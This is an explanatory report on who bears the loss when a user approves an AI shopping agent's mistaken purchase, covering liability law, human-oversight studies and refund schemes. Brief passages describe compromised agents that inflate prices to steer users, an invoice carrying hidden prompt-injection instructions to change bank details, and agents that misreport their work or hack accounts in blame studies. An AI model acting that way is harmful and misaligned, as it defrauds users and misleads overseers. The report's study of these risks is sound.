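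An agent's mistake could still cause harm that the Directive covers. If a defective agent deleted the user's family photographs while searching for a receipt, the user could claim for the lost data. If it ordered an incompatible part that set fire to the kitchen, the user could claim for that damage too, although the agent provider would argue that the part or its installation was the real cause. In the UK, strict product liability remains largely limited to physical goods, according to Coyle.

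### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute went further in model rules that its members adopted on 15 April 2025, as it announced in *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are a proposal for lawmakers and have no legal force.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Article 6 would require providers to let the consumer confirm or object to each contract, or opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and warnings about problematic sellers. Article 22 would limit the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected.

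Article 22 of the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* departs from the interim report, which kept the consumer bound by the contract with the seller even when the assistant did something its creators had not anticipated. Under the final rules, a user whose agent booked a flight for the wrong week on a standing instruction might owe the airline nothing. The airline would then bear the loss at first, though it could not have known about the error. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to sellers at the webinar. The model rules also address providers' liability to third parties, which could give the airline a way to pass the loss on.

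Tang also thought that some of the liability rules might burden providers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who works on digital contract law, welcomed the project but warned that some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation. His reservations suggest that the Commission is unlikely to copy the rules unchanged. Meanwhile, the European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms for digital assistants, a project that runs until March 2027, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

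Article 22 would probably not help the user in the flight case. The user did not expect the agent's choice of week, but the purchase went ahead because the user confirmed it, and confirmation is one of the safeguards in Article 6 for keeping consumers in control.

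## How closely do people check what they approve?

People miss many of the errors on the screens they approve. In two experiments from 2026, participants approved between 24% and 86% of the harmful actions that researchers had planted among an AI agent's requests. Neither these experiments nor the other studies described below involved real purchases with participants' own money, so they can't show how often shoppers would notice the wrong week on a €420 ticket.

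The question matters mainly for claims against the agent provider, where a user's carelessness can reduce the damages.

### Bank payments before AI agents

Banks relied on customers to check payments long before AI agents existed. In the 2000s, banks often sent customers a text message with the payment details and a one-time code. The customer was supposed to compare the details with the payment they intended and type the code into the bank's website. If malicious software on the computer had changed the destination account, the message would show the wrong account number.

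AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, tested whether people would notice altered account numbers when authorizing payments. According to *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), a press release from Queensland University of Technology, participants played customers at a simulated bank, and the researchers altered some of the account numbers. 21% of the altered payments still went through when about half the digits or more were wrong, and 61% did when only one of the eight digits was wrong.

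These figures are dated, and the participants had no money at stake. Modern banking apps also usually show the payee and the amount on the approval screen. But dynamic linking still depends on the user checking the payee, because the code matches whatever payee the screen shows.

The gap between 21% and 61% is still informative. Two coffee machines may have model numbers that differ by one character, so the appliance case looks more like the one-digit change. A wrong date may be easier to spot because dates, unlike account numbers, mean something to the person reading them.

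Banks normally assumed that customers were responsible for any payment they confirmed with a code. In *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010), Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang argued that this assumption would be unreasonable if a significant proportion of users could not carry out the check correctly.

### People supervising agents that shop and browse

People supervised the agent fairly well in the study closest to shopping, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched an agent use mock websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden information and harmful default settings. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't identified the trick. When the agent asked for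 confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined what it had done.

However, their attention narrowed to what the agent had chosen. One participant accepted the bin bags the agent picked, then went back to the website, saw that the bags might be too small and said they would not have chosen them. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." An approval screen for the wrong coffee machine creates the same problem, because it shows the machine the agent picked and the user has to remember which one they asked for.

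The traps in that study were on the websites, whereas *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) observed mistakes that an agent made by itself. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets people watch and correct an agent as it browses. The agent's tasks included adding a pizza to an online basket and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

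One of the nine completed pizza attempts was wrong. The participant had read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed this, although the basket contained only two. Ten of the twelve completed aquarium attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. The sample is tiny, but these are ordinary errors of the kind in the flight case, and nobody was trying to deceive the user.

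People do worse when someone has manipulated the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. When the only warning was a general notice at the start, fewer than one in ten later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, anything unusual. In a travel task, the agent inflated one option's price to steer the user towards another, and about 8% noticed. People would probably catch an unintended mistake more often than this if the screen showed accurate information.

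### People approving an agent's coding work

Programmers approve far more agent actions than shoppers do, so the most data comes from coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that they accepted 97%.

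Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to see what people miss. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic used it to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They knew the researchers were evaluating them but didn't know on what. A line of code is also harder to read than a price and a date.

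In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people more time and a smaller task. Each of 36 participants used an agent to write six short Python functions in two rounds of three. In each round, one function contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 10 of 36 of these defects in the first round (27.8%). After seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%).

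In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes when they found the defect. A user who says "I was sure it was the right week" may therefore be sincere, but their confidence is little evidence of how well they checked.

Knowledge of the subject helped people fix defects, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Beginners in Python fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. By analogy, someone who often books flights might be better at checking a booking made by an AI agent than someone who often uses agents, but the study didn't test that.

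### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

It is tempting to read Anthropic's 97% as proof that users click without looking. Suppose instead that a shopping agent proposes 100 purchases, of which 98 are correct and two are wrong. Four users could respond like this:

| What the user does | Approval rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects both wrong purchases | 98% | 2 of 2 |
| Rejects one wrong purchase | 99% | 1 of 2 |
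| Rejects one correct purchase by mistake | 99% | 0 of 2 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 2 |

The second and third users have the same approval rate, but one caught half the errors and the other caught none. The figure that matters is:

detection rate = wrong proposals rejected ÷ all wrong proposals

For the second user that is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Calculating it requires knowing which proposals were wrong, which an approval log doesn't show. If 3% of Claude Code's prompts had been bad and users had rejected exactly those, a 97% approval rate would mean they had made no mistakes. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The test with planted commands is much better evidence than the approval rate that people overlook things.

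Users of the same product rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. A €420 order is probably more like a plan than like one in a long run of routine commands, so the 97% figure would be a poor guide to how people treat purchases.

Other evidence also suggests that some approvals are careless. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 agent users about their habits before testing a new permission system on them. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An agent provider therefore cannot use a record of 99 quick approvals alone to show that the user trusted the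 agent to choose freely, or that they failed to read the hundredth screen.

### Automation bias and habituation

Researchers use two main ideas to explain missed errors. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something seen repeatedly, such as a cookie banner.

Automation bias can make a user fail to notice that the agent chose the wrong week, even on their first purchase, because the agent seems competent and its summary looks complete. Habituation should affect someone who has already approved 50 grocery orders, but not a first-time user. Asking for approval less often should reduce habituation but would do little about automation bias. Reducing that bias requires making errors easier to see.

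Anthropic's results fit both. Testers rejected only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much time to habituate. The rate later fell to 5%, as we would expect from habituation, though tiredness could also explain the decline.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found automation bias. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. An agent that compares fares from three airlines and picks the cheapest has followed a reasonable process, even if it searched the wrong week.

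Seeing an agent fail can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that a single success restores trust.

Automation bias is probably a greater danger than habituation when someone approves an expensive flight, because few people approve enough flights to get used to the approval screen. Habituation is more likely to affect small, frequent purchases.

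### Which approval screens help

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of approval screens. Eighty unpaid volunteers each saw one of four screen designs and judged 12 requests from an agent, covering email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions.

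In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the full invoice data. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to what the agent did earlier and to the user's instruction.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
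|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the original instruction and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether also stating the consequence helped, because after statistical adjustment the plausible range for its effect ran from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to about four points more. The better screens also took longer to read, and people using them rejected slightly more good requests. Half the requests were bad, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than a shopper whose agent is usually right.

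In the flight case, the best design would quote the user's request for the second week of June directly above a ticket for the third week. Hossain and colleagues quoted the user's original words, which matters because an agent restating the request could repeat its misreading.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and concluded that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. A shopping screen with a product name and a total is easier to understand than a command, but it may still leave out the original request.

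A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In an exploratory comparison of three designs, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants recognised 65% of wrong answers with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. They then built a new display based on the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

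Interrupting the user may help a little. In Li and colleagues' travel task, an alert that stopped the user and required a response raised the share who noticed a problem from about 8% to 15%. The paper gives inconsistent numbers for how many people saw each kind of warning, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers suggest that alerts work better when the user can easily verify the problem. Checking a travel itinerary takes much more effort than glancing at a letter's format.

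### Asking less often, automatic checks and delays

The case for asking users to approve fewer transactions rests partly on assumptions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered, and the best policy changed with the assumed level of fatigue. Users might check a flight purchase more closely if a shopping agent stopped asking them about groceries, but the simulation can't establish that.

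When an agent asks for confirmation may matter as much as how often it asks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared a single confirmation at the end of a task with checks at intermediate points. They chose those points with a mathematical model used to balance the time spent checking against the time needed to redo work after an error. In a test with 48 people, the intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. These results don't show that people caught more errors. Still, an agent that asked the user to confirm the travel dates before it searched would give them one fact to check instead of a whole itinerary.

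Software can also do part of the checking. Alzomai and colleagues proposed having a phone photograph the payment on the computer screen and compare it with the bank's text message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, the software read the details correctly 49 times. An agent provider could compare the request with the order without a camera.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. But in an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The check looks for dangerous actions, so its success doesn't show that similar software would recognise the wrong coffee machine.

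None of these studies tested a delay before an expensive purchase. Amazon's 24-hour cancellation period gives shoppers a second chance to notice a mistake, but it is unknown whether they would use it to reread the order. The user could also lose a cheap fare during a delay.

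## Is it fair to hold the user responsible for clicking approve?

In the flight case, the user deserves some of the blame, because the screen showed the wrong week and they could have declined the purchase. Making the user bear the whole €420 is harder to justify. The provider built the agent that made the mistake and designed the screen on which the user missed it, yet it loses nothing unless the user brings a successful claim.

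### Control and blame at Three Mile Island

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, applies the idea to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling water. The reactor shut down and backup systems started automatically, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup water couldn't get through because workers had left another valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's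 position.

The operators had no direct reading of the cooling-water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's organisation, but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make it worse, but other people had designed the control room. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters and told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. Elish writes that the operators made incorrect decisions because they had incorrect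 information.

She doesn't think every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician a reading of no dose. Investigators traced the problem to the software, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

### A test for approvals

Elish compares what the operators could do in each accident. The Therac-25 technician couldn't see the fault. The Three Mile Island operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to correct it. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had enough information to recover, but confusing alarms and controls made that information hard to use.

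Her comparison suggests a test for approvals: how much could the person see, understand and change, and how much of the blame or cost do they bear? Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, use a similar principle from earlier research:

responsibility ≤ ability to control the outcome

The principle that blame should be proportionate to control rules out putting all the blame on someone who had little control, even though nobody can measure either precisely. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) likewise describes it as unfair to blame people for failing at a supervisory role they could not have carried out.

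In the flight case, the user had considerable control. The dates were on the screen, reading them took no expertise, and the user knew which week they wanted. Declining would have cost nothing and prevented the whole loss. The user couldn't see where the agent's search had gone wrong, but didn't need to see that to notice the dates were wrong.

Small changes to the screen can alter that judgement. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of people and machines, describes operators who had the wrong information, had learned to trust a system that seemed to need little oversight, or had to decide too quickly. Each situation has a counterpart in shopping:

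| Version of the flight case | Could the user see the error? | Could the user understand and stop it? | Fair share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates shown, no time pressure | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Date hidden behind a "details" link | Only by opening the link | Yes, after opening it | Little |
| Fortieth approval of the day | Yes | Yes, but with less attention to spare | Depends on why there were forty |
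| Two seconds to decide | Barely | Only by refusing without reading | Very little |

The hidden date resembles the missing reading at Three Mile Island. A careful user might notice that the flight summary has no date and open the link, so the user isn't entirely blameless. But the provider chose to put the price on the first screen and the date on the second.

When a user faces 40 approval requests, it matters who caused them. If the agent stopped 39 times to ask about seats and luggage, the provider used up the user's attention on trivial questions. If the user started 40 purchases and hurried through the approvals, the fault is mostly the user's. A user who could have waited until the next morning to approve the flight also has less of an excuse.

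Two seconds is too short for a real check, since people typically took about 16 seconds on even the simplest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. The user's position also depends on what happens when the countdown ends. If the offer lapses, a cautious user loses a cheap fare but no money. If the agent buys the ticket anyway, the user has not approved anything, and the bank would struggle to show that they consented.

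Hiding the date makes the user much less blameworthy and strengthens a claim against the provider, but the bank will probably still refuse a refund if the user tapped to approve.

### Blame, liability and loss

Moral blame concerns whether someone deserves criticism. Legal liability concerns whom the law obliges to pay, and financial loss is the money someone is missing at the end. A user can bear one of these without the others:

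- A user who ignores the model number on the screen may deserve blame, but can return the coffee machine and lose only the postage.
- A user whose screen hid the date may deserve almost no blame and still lose €420.
- A user who must pay the airline loses nothing if the agent provider reimburses the ticket out of goodwill.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and expressly leaves aside theories of legal liability, so her concept can't settle who should pay for the ticket. But she warns that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they are at fault. A shopper who feels foolish about the coffee machine might never send it back, even though the 14-day right to withdraw doesn't depend on fault.

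*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* notes that the nearest human operator is often the easiest person to sue. In a shopping dispute, nobody has to sue the user, who has already paid and bears the loss unless someone else acts.

### The case for holding the user responsible

The user was the last person who could have stopped the purchase, and could have done so by reading one line. If that line was clearly visible, this is a strong argument for holding the user responsible. A rule that ignored this argument would treat attentive and careless users alike.

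The user also chose to delegate and benefits from doing so. Someone who saves an hour on every booking can fairly accept some risk that a booking will go wrong. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study similarly blamed drivers of partly automated cars because the drivers had chosen to use the technology and should have known it could fail.

The airline relied on the order too, with no reason to suspect a mistake.

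Unconditional refunds could also make users careless, and some would blame the agent for purchases they merely regretted. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) raise a comparable worry that drivers may learn to leave the car's mistakes uncorrected if people blame the car for crashes.

### What the agent provider controls

The airline relied on the order, which is a good reason for the airline not to pay. But that doesn't help decide whether the user or the agent provider should. The provider also profits from delegation, through subscriptions or commissions. If it advertises the agent as a way to save effort, it has a weak case for blaming customers who put less effort into checking transactions.

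The provider decides what the screen shows, how often the agent interrupts the user and how long the user has to answer. It could have made the check easier, or done it for the user by comparing the request with the order.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) presents an argument for holding the company that deploys an AI system liable for its errors, without fully committing to it. Under American law, an employer is generally liable for an employee's wrongful acts at work and can't escape that liability by pointing to the employee's independence. If a travel agency's clerk booked the wrong week, the agency could hardly tell the customer to pursue the clerk instead. But the comparison doesn't fully resolve the flight case, because a customer who had confirmed the clerk's booking in writing might have to share the loss.

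The argument about carelessness applies to providers as well. If users always bear the loss once they tap approve, the provider has less reason to spend money on preventing errors. Awad and Levine point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants, because people blamed drivers for crashes. Regulation then forced the companies to design cars that protect people in a crash.

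The approval step may exist mainly to move liability away from the provider. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users while providers disclaim the harm. Its example is a nurse blamed for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines. Elish describes a 2015 proposal by Tesla that drivers "sign off" on an automated lane change by operating the turn signal. Elon Musk said at the time that drivers could not yet abdicate responsibility, even as the company promoted the car's autonomy.

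This criticism doesn't fit every shopping approval. EU and UK law often requires users to authenticate a payment, and an approval step can let them stop an unwanted purchase. A company's motives are also hard to prove, and Elish accepts that moral crumple zones can arise by accident. Whether the check works is a more useful question. Users have real control when the screen shows their original request next to the order and gives them time to compare the two. A screen with only a price and a button gives the provider a record to rely on but does little to protect the user.

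### How people divide blame between drivers and cars

Awad, Levine and six colleagues ran five studies in which participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In the main scenarios, a human and a machine shared control. One was the primary driver, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. On a 100-point scale, participants rated how much each was to blame and, in some studies, how much each caused the death.

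When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. The gap was about 17 points in the first two studies and between 2.6 and 10.7 points in the other three. It was smallest in the fifth study, which used a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, so the general public may blame the human only slightly more.

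In the flight case, the agent picks the wrong week and the user doesn't stop it, so the case has the same structure as a crash in which both drivers fail. In the second study, blame and responsibility ratings for the machine or its maker averaged 75.6 when a fully automated car failed, but 59.5 when a human backup driver failed too. If people judge shopping agents similarly, a user's approval could reduce the blame they assign to the provider, even if the agent makes the same mistake.

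Beckers and colleagues tested whether people excuse a driver who was less able to prevent a crash. Their 238 participants each read one of five versions of a story in which a car suddenly signals its driver to take over. In some versions, the driver was reading the news or daydreaming. Participants accepted that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but held them no less responsible. They rated the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer. A user who approves a mistaken transaction on the fortieth approval of the day might therefore still be blamed, even by people who agree that nobody could stay alert for that long.

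Other research has mixed findings. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that blame depends on both physical control and whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite driving studies in which people blamed the automated system more than the human.

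### How people divide blame when an AI agent acts

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants assigned blame after an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had told it only to make money and the AI chose the method, the AI's average blame score was 73.7 out of 100 and the user's was 49.7. When the user had also told it to hack the accounts, the AI's score was 47.4 and the user's was 86.7. Adding a developer that had skipped security tests lowered the user's score in the first situation but left the AI's largely unchanged.

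A standing instruction to find a flight resembles the first situation, because the user sets a goal and the agent decides how to reach it. Exact approval is harder to classify, because the user accepted the wrong week without choosing it, and none of the stories included a user who approved the AI's plan before it acted.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign blame that they first place on an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI that deleted business data. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

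About 36% of the jurors had assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Three jurors who began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript then revised it in different ways:

| Division of fault | Victim | AI user | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| Juror who increased every share in proportion | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
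| Juror who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), jurors shifted at least part of its share to the victim or the user. Much of this shift came from jurors who raised everyone's share in proportion. Only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase.

In the flight case, the user is also the victim, so one person bears both shares. If a court applied the three revised divisions to the €420 ticket, the user would bear 45% (€189), 53% (about €223) or 70% (€294) of the loss.

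Nguyen and colleagues found more encouraging results than Beckers and colleagues for users who had little control. When two parties had both accidentally contributed to the harm, jurors usually assigned at least as much fault to the one with the greater duty and capacity to prevent it. This held for 84% of the pairs, compared with about 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault.

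None of these experiments involved a shopper who approved the wrong purchase. A driver may have seconds to prevent a death, while a shopper can usually take a minute to prevent a €420 loss, so people might judge the shopper more harshly. But the shopper hurts only themselves, which could make people more forgiving. Participants also judged invented events and had no money at stake. The findings are a reason to expect that people will blame a user more for having approved a mistaken transaction, but they don't show how much more.

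### Who consumers think should pay

Riskified (2026), a company that sells fraud detection to online merchants, surveyed 2,000 online shoppers in the United States and the UK. It asked who should be responsible for unauthorised purchases by AI:

| Who should be responsible | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The AI platform | 50.8% |
| The retailer or brand | 23.2% |
| The shopper | 18.7% |

These figures don't show that most shoppers would excuse someone who approved the wrong flight. Riskified's key findings refer only to "unauthorized purchases", while the body of its April press release says "unauthorized or erroneous". Neither description mentions a purchase the shopper saw and accepted, and people may be much less willing to make the platform pay for one.

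Riskified also has a commercial interest because it sells merchants guarantees against chargebacks. It benefits when merchants worry about who will pay for agents' purchases, and its customers would rather the AI platform paid than the retailer. In the same survey, 73.9% of respondents expected strong safeguards, such as a fingerprint or a one-time password, for every transaction. Many shoppers therefore seem to want the platform to take responsibility and to have an approval step that the platform could later use to deny it.

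## Who could be made to bear the loss instead?

When a user approves an AI agent's mistaken transaction, lawmakers could make the agent's provider, the bank or an insurer bear the loss, or split it among them. The provider is usually the strongest candidate because it can often prevent an agent's errors more cheaply than its customers can. UK banks already refund many fraud victims who approved the payment themselves, but that scheme is poorly suited to honest mistakes.

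### Who can prevent the error most cheaply?

Many legal economists argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The aim is to minimise the combined cost of mistakes and precautions, regardless of who is morally to blame.

Suppose an agent makes one million purchases, of which 5,000 are mistakes that cost €100 each, for a total loss of €500,000. If users checked every purchase, their time would cost €125,000 (12.5 cents per purchase) and they would prevent 40% of the loss. Software that compares each order with the request would cost the provider €50,000 and prevent 50% of the loss.

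net gain = loss prevented − cost of prevention

User checks: €200,000 − €125,000 = €75,000

Provider's fix: €250,000 − €50,000 = €200,000

The provider's fix is better by €125,000. If the provider bears the loss, spending €50,000 on the fix saves it €250,000.

Other assumptions can reverse the ranking:

| Assumption changed | Net gain from user checks | Net gain from provider's fix |
|---|---|---|
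| None | €75,000 | €200,000 |
| The fix costs €200,000 | €75,000 | €50,000 |
| The fix prevents only 20% of the loss | €75,000 | €50,000 |
| Users prevent 70% of the loss | €225,000 | €200,000 |

Experiments on approval have produced very different detection rates, so the 40% figure is only a guess. The answer also depends on the type of error, because software can easily compare two dates, but only the user knows what they meant by a "nice" hotel.

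Adding a second precaution can cost more than it saves. If the fix has already halved the errors and users catch 40% of the rest, their checks save another €100,000 but still cost €125,000.

Checking makes more sense for expensive purchases. After the fix, one purchase in 400 is wrong, so a check that catches 40% of errors has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss. If the check costs 12.5 cents, it is worth making when the loss it could prevent is above €125. It is therefore worth checking a €420 flight, but not a €15 grocery order.

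### How UK banks refund approved payments

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a payment. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, sets out the main terms:

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who can claim | Individuals, microenterprises and eligible charities |
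| Payments covered | Transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the UK's main systems for same-day transfers |
| Time limit | 13 months |
| Maximum refund | £85,000 per claim, though a bank can pay more |
| Excess | Up to £100, if the bank chooses to apply it |
| Division of the cost | Half each for the sending and receiving banks |
| Main exclusions | Disputes over the quality, delivery or terms of goods and services; most transfers between a customer's own accounts |

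Suppose a fraudster persuades a customer to transfer £420 for a fake flight. The customer's bank can deduct the £100 excess and refund £320, then recover £160 from the bank that received the money.

The scheme also sets a standard of care for customers. They must take account of relevant warnings, report the fraud promptly, answer the bank's questions and, where required, agree to a police report. A bank can refuse a refund because of a breach only if the customer was grossly negligent.

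PSR (2026) figures for the scheme's first 18 months show that banks rejected only 3% of claims on the ground that the customer had not taken enough care. They returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in reimbursable claims, and closed 82% of claims within five business days.

Frontier Economics also counted frauds outside the scheme and found that the overall share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, although some of that variation reflects differences in how firms record claims.

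The scheme also seems to have encouraged prevention. In the scheme's first year, the value of this fraud was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so Frontier Economics estimates a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Fraud fell most at the firms that had previously had the most, which suggests that the scheme caused at least part of the improvement. But the scheme applied to the whole market at once, so there is no comparison group, and some criminals may have moved to payments it doesn't cover.

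Critics of refunds worry that they will make customers careless. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator saw no evidence of significant moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. This is only mildly reassuring for agent purchases. Just 24% of consumers knew about the fraud refund policy, so it couldn't have made most of them careless, but an agent provider might advertise its refunds to every customer.

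### Why an agent's error differs from fraud

In the UK scheme's first year, banks refunded payments their customers had approved, with no obvious harm to the payment system. The scheme also shows that liability can push firms to invest in prevention. Neither result establishes that banks should pay when a customer approves an AI agent's booking of the wrong flight.

In a fraud, the receiving bank holds the account the criminal uses and can monitor it for suspicious activity. Making the bank pay half the loss gives it a reason to do so. In the flight case, the money goes to a genuine airline, whose bank cannot know that the passenger wanted a different week, so charging that bank €210 would not prevent similar mistakes.

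Unlike most fraud victims, the user may also have something of value to return, such as the new coffee machine in the appliance case. A refund rule for agent errors would have to require users to return the goods where possible, and it would have to cover only the remaining loss.

False claims would also be harder to detect. A bank investigating fraud can examine the recipient's account, but it can't tell an agent's error from a user's change of mind without the agent provider's records.

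Freshfields warns that banks' total exposure could be significant if lawmakers applied the fraud model to agents, because agents can pay quickly and often. The existing scheme already makes banks pay when criminals find their victims through other companies' services. In a statement on the evaluation, the PSR said that technology firms and telecoms companies must also help tackle fraud. Copying the scheme for agents without a way to charge the agent's provider would again leave banks paying for losses that arise through another company's service.

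Prompt injection is closer to the fraud the scheme was designed for. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical microbusiness whose agent pays invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details. The business would qualify for the scheme, but the rules require the fraudster to deceive the *consumer*, not the consumer's software, as do the EU's rules on bank impersonation.

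In *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, the law firm Pinsent Masons expects that lawmakers will probably need to extend the scheme to cover manipulated agents. It says they would also have to decide whether the developer should pay when the weakness was in its software. Extending the scheme could help the microbusiness, but it still wouldn't cover an agent that misreads a date without outside interference.

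### Five ways to move the loss

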